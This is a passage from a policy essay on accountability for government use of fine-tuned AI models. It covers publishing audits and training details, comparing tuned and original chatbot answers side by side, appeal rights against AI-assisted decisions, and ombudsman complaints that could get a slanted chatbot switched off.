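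Publication exposes abuses that the people affected would never notice. A safety institute can usually publish a redacted report and give the full version to a parliamentary committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. A ministry with a fine-tuned chatbot should publish what the training was supposed to change, where the data came from and how the answers differ from the original model's. It should also let outsiders put the same questions to both versions, since a political slant is easiest to see when the answers are side by side. A public register of adapters would solve the problem of the twenty agencies.

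#### Appeal

A developer ordered to hand over a model needs a quick way to challenge the order before the training starts, because a court can't undo a leak. People who receive a decision from a tuned model need a way to contest that decision. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that the US Constitution often requires the government to let people contest decisions about them, and that such challenges can reveal systematic errors. If forty people appeal against the same wrong sentence in a benefits letter, the ministry has found a fault in its training data.

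*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, found that an agency can have a duty that no resident can invoke. The agency could meet every internal requirement without the affected person ever learning that it had used AI. If a tuned model helped write a letter, the letter should therefore say so and name a human official who can change the decision.

Individual appeals won't stop a slanted chatbot, because it makes no decision to appeal against. An independent ombudsman or a civil society group would need the right to bring a complaint on the public's behalf, and a court would need the power to order the ministry to switch off the tuned version.
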